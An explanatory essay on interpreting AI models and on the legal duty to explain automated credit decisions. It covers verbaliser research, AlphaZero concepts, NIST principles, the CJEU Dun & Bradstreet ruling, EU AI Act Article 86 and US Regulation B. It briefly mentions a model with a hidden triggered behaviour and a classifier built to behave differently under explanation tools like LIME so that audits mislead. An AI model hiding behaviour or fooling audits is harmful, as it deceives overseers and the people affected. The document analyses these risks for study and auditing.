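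Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, knowing that east is impossible now helps. The table compares this method with the standard one on the same three models, and its last column shows how often a language model could answer questions about the source text from the description alone.

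| Model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The descriptions became more accurate and better written without losing much information, though most of their claims were still unsupported. The compass example shows why the old reward misses some information, but Lek and colleagues leave open why the new one should lead to fewer false claims.

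Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of activations at earlier words. They also added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate.

When they applied that reward throughout training, the verbaliser became vague instead. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary verbaliser mentioned Berkeley and Loyola University in Chicago. The verbaliser trained for accuracy wrote "likely university setting", which was true but gave the reader very little information.

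Training for longer didn't reliably help either. Every score improved during the first 100 rounds, but after that the descriptions got worse at naming the method a model had used on a maths problem and stopped getting better at revealing whether a misleading hint had changed its answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. If so, the hospital doctor who wants to know whether the family doctor's opinion swayed the model's diagnosis should still delete that opinion and run the model again.

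Dingeto's repair changes the model under study. During extra training of Pythia-160M, a small open model, simple classifiers predicted from its activations whether certain chosen words had appeared in the text. This pushed the model to store that information in an easily readable form. A new classifier could then check the verbaliser's claims about those words. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary chose false words that kept the reconstruction score high, the figures were 95% with the extra training and 51% without it.

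The verbaliser remained unreliable. About 45% of the words it mentioned had appeared in the text, up from 6%. The method is therefore trustworthy only because of the classifier, which covers only content that someone chose in advance. The classifier also can't show that the model uses that content. Altering the activations barely changed behaviour in Dingeto's tests. Similarly, Dalton could read the carry in Olmo-3 but mostly failed to change the answer by flipping it.

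### Concepts without a word

All these methods describe activations in existing words, but a model may have concepts that people have no words for. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its famous 37th move in the second game greatly surprised expert players. Hewitt and colleagues think the move may have come from a general concept that people still don't understand.

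A verbaliser would have to approximate such a concept with familiar words or leave it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words at all. For example, a model with a hidden behaviour may not be able to state what triggers it.

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words. A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. We have no word for the exact position of the chairs around one table because we would hardly ever use it, and a listener learns almost nothing from the word "thing". In their comparison, a complete account of a network's computation is too specific, like a word for the position of the chairs, and testing only the network's outputs is too general, like "thing".

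They also show how to teach a model a new word. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers. The researchers add a list for the new word and adjust only those numbers, leaving the model's weights unchanged, until prompts containing the word get the intended kind of response. They made one word for answers of a required length and another for varied answers. A third stands for whatever the model rates as a good answer, so a user can include it in an ordinary request and learn about the model's standards from the response.

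The title of their paper claims more than its argument supports. They grant that existing words might describe any concept at enough length, but object that long descriptions are unwieldy and hard to combine. Without "house", for example, we couldn't say "houseboat". That is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't show that we can't understand AI without them. They also acknowledge that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Doctors could agree on a name for the texture that a network responds to outside a tumour, and discuss it for years without knowing what it indicates.

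### Teaching by example

People can sometimes learn a concept without a word for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. They searched its activations for the simplest directions that accounted for a planned sequence of moves. They discarded directions that contained nothing new compared with human games or that another program couldn't learn to use.

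For each remaining concept, they collected positions in which AlphaZero had applied it. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage.

Four of the world's best grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried again. They found AlphaZero's choices more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The study had only four players and compared them only with their own earlier results, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from learning to expect strange moves. Still, it is the best evidence so far that people can learn a concept from a model's internals without anyone having put it into words.

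Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero's concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke the usual human principles, so the concepts may not have been completely alien. The grandmasters already had words for attacking, regrouping and the queen's side, but they lacked a sense of when AlphaZero would give up one for another. Examples may teach this better than a definition.

### Who can learn a new kind of explanation

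This suggests that explanations can take forms their recipients don't already know. Most patients are unfamiliar with the idea of "enhancement," and doctors had to learn what it looks like on a scan. Researchers have learned to read diagrams of a model's features, which are even stranger.

But learning takes time and a suitable background. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because they were close enough to AlphaZero's level to generalise from a few positions. A beginner who saw the queen retreat would probably have learned only that queens sometimes retreat. Lucie only wants to know why a bank refused her mortgage, so she has no reason to study dozens of other applications first. A familiar form of explanation is nearly always better for her. A bank's auditor who will examine the same model for years could reasonably spend a week learning an unfamiliar form.

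Practice alone doesn't guarantee that people learn the right thing. A few people in Rawshan and colleagues' experiments invented rules that the model didn't use. Chess players can discover such a mistake quickly because a strong program will refute a bad move, but a doctor may have to wait years to find out whether a prediction was right.

A hospital could still test whether its doctors had learned a network's concept. It could show them scans on which the network had responded strongly to the unexplained texture, next to similar scans on which it hadn't, and then ask them to sort new scans into the two groups. Doctors who sorted them correctly would have learned the concept, even if they couldn't describe it.

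## What the law and official standards require

When a bank turns down a loan, laws in Europe and the United States entitle the applicant to an explanation. The explanation has to be both understandable to the applicant and true of the decision. Official texts mostly treat these as separate duties.

### Four principles from NIST

The separation is clearest in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The paper proposes the following non-binding principles for any AI system that is supposed to be explainable.

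- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

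The principle called "explanation" is deliberately weak. A bank could satisfy it by sending every rejected applicant the same sentence. The "meaningful" principle requires that the applicant can understand the explanation, but people can understand false explanations, so Phillips and colleagues made accuracy a separate principle. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a model can be right to refuse a loan and still give a false reason. The "knowledge limits" principle would apply to an applicant whose form lists a debt of $30 million by mistake, since the model should pass that form to a person instead of scoring it.

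Researchers can test "meaningful" by measuring simulatability, and "explanation accuracy" by erasing whatever the explanation marks as important. Phillips and colleagues let the required detail vary with the audience. A professor of neuroscience explains a finding differently to a colleague than to an undergraduate, and both explanations can be accurate. Phillips and colleagues don't specify how much an explanation can leave out before it becomes inaccurate.

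They also conclude that people often don't meet these principles. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. Forensic scientists frequently mislead or confuse juries when they explain evidence. Holding machines to both principles therefore sets a higher standard than many professionals meet. That seems reasonable for a loan model, because a bank can change one fact on a form and rerun the model, which it can't do with a loan officer.

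### A refused phone contract

In the most important European case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them.

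The company told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand her score. There were also signs that the explanation was untrue, because the information she received showed that she had very good credit, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must give it in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The fictional bank that showed Lucie 150,000 connections would not meet this standard, although everything it showed her was true.

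The Court derived both requirements from the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. An intelligible but false account would be no more useful to them than an unintelligible one. It could have led CK to spend months arguing that equal weighting was unfair when the company had never used it.

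"Meaningful" has a broader meaning here than in the NIST principles. The Court compared the GDPR's language versions and found that some emphasise how useful or relevant the information is, and others how important it is. The English and German words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't satisfy only the easiest one.

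In a press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to give them a counterfactual explanation, which tells them how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. A single counterfactual probably wouldn't satisfy the ruling, though, because it doesn't show what else affected the result.

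None of this requires a company to describe individual neurons. "Procedure and principles" is closer to Marr's algorithmic level than his implementation level. The bank can read the principles directly from the model if it is a weighted sum, but someone has to discover them first if it is a neural network.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. As of August 2026, the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

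### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer at Ana's bank considers the model's score and then decides for themselves, the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, adopted in 2024, was written for such cases, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can require an organisation that used an AI system to explain, clearly and meaningfully, what part the system played in reaching a decision and what "the main elements of the decision" were. This right applies only to decisions based on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, excluding critical infrastructure systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

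Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, notes that assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Kowalski reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human is involved.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed many of the Act's rules but not Article 86. Article 86 therefore keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, confirms that provisions the amendment did not delay apply from that day. However, the rules that classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. No rule in force makes a bank's system high-risk during the 16 months between those dates, so it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 against a bank in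 that period.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before its rules for them start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means that a private bank that introduced its model in 2026 and never redesigned it might never owe Ana an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not they redesign their systems.

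Article 86 contains no phrase like "actually applied", but it implies some duty of accuracy, since a false account of the system's role would hardly explain that role. The phrase "the main elements of the decision" is vaguer. If Ana's loan officer nearly always follows the score, the officer's stated reasons could be sincere and still omit everything that made the score low.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

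American law reached a similar position decades earlier. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or when the applicant asks. Lenders cannot just say that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. These duties were in force at the end of 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible, proposed amendments to Regulation B that November, but they concerned discrimination, not the statement of reasons.

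The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, without leaving out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to mention it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. In a 2022 circular, the Bureau wrote that lenders can't excuse themselves by arguing that their algorithm is too complex to understand.

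The commentary requires less detail than the EU ruling. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the American duty also covers refusals made without a computer.

Lenders have some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The commentary accepts two methods, which compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either applicants who only just qualified or all applicants. This table uses invented averages and takes Ana's figures from the earlier loan model, which requires a score of 1.5.

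| | Income | Debt | Years employed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| Average of those who just qualified | +1.7 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average of all applicants | +2.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 2.4 |

Compared with people who only just qualified, Ana falls furthest behind on debt, by 0.4 points. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on income, by 0.8 points. The bank could lawfully list either first in her notice. Both reasons are true, but they depend on different comparisons, and the commentary doesn't require the bank to tell Ana which one it made.

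### Three notices for Ana

Suppose the bank's model refuses Ana automatically. It counts only the years in her current job. The bank could send her this:

> We gave equal weight to your income, your debts and the years you have worked. Unfortunately, your score was too low.

Anyone can understand this, but it is false. The model gives the three facts different weights and ignores earlier jobs. Ana might send the bank proof of eight years with previous employers, but that couldn't change her score. The notice also fails the American test, because a low score isn't a specific reason.

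The bank could instead send her the calculation:

> *s* = 0.4*x*₁ − 0.3*x*₂ + 0.2*x*₃; ***x*** = (4, 3, 2); *s* = 1.1; *τ* = 1.5.

Everything here is correct, and an engineer with the documentation could reproduce the decision from it, but Ana can't tell that *x*₂ is her debt in tens of thousands of dollars. Labelling the symbols would solve much of the problem when there are only three facts, but it wouldn't make a formula with thousands of terms understandable.

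A notice that meets both tests is longer than either:

> A computer program refused your application. It used your income ($40,000), your debts ($30,000) and your time in your current job (two years). Income and time in the job raise your score, and debts lower it. You scored 1.1 and needed 1.5. The biggest difference between you and people who only just qualified was your debts. If nothing else had changed, you would have qualified with debts of $16,600 or less, an income of $50,000 or more, or four years in your job. Earlier jobs don't count, so changing employer would lower your score. If any of these figures is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

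This notice states the comparison behind its main reason and warns Ana about the mistake she was most likely to make. It leaves out the weights. She can correct a figure or decide what to do next without them, but she might need them to argue that the bank gives debt too much importance. The Court's ruling doesn't settle whether she could insist on getting them.

### Checking whether a notice is true

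Ana can check the figures for her income and debts, but not whether the model used them as the explanation describes. The Austrian court that referred CK's case had the same worry, since a company can write whatever it likes if nobody can verify its explanation.

That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

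The loan example shows why such a list would work. Ana and Ben have the same income and years of employment, but Ana owes $20,000 more and scores 0.6 lower, so each $10,000 of debt must lower the score by 0.3 points. Adding Carla's data and score gives three equations for three weights, which is enough to work out all the weights and disprove the claim that they are equal. The list would also reveal Ben's and Carla's finances to Ana, and the bank's formula to any competitor who got the list from her.

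The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure doesn't establish which test an explanation has to pass or how much error is acceptable. A year's worth of scores would rarely be enough to reconstruct the rule a neural network uses.

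Running the model on invented applications is a better check, but a dishonest lender can defeat it. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a classifier behaved differently on real data and on the slightly altered copies that tools like LIME produce. A lender could use this trick to discriminate against real applicants while the tool reported that only income and debt mattered. An auditor therefore needs access to the system the lender actually uses, including any software around the model, and to records of past decisions to compare with the test results.

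The amended AI Act lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation about a high-risk system through the national authority that supervises it. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone broke the law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests. But the rules that require companies to write most of this documentation have been postponed until December 2027, so for now there may be little to request.

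An auditor may also have to look for things that no individual notice would contain. Ana's notice could be entirely true and still not tell her how many women the bank had turned down because it ignores work before a career break. To find out, an auditor could rescore every application with the earlier years included and count how many more women than men would have got a loan.
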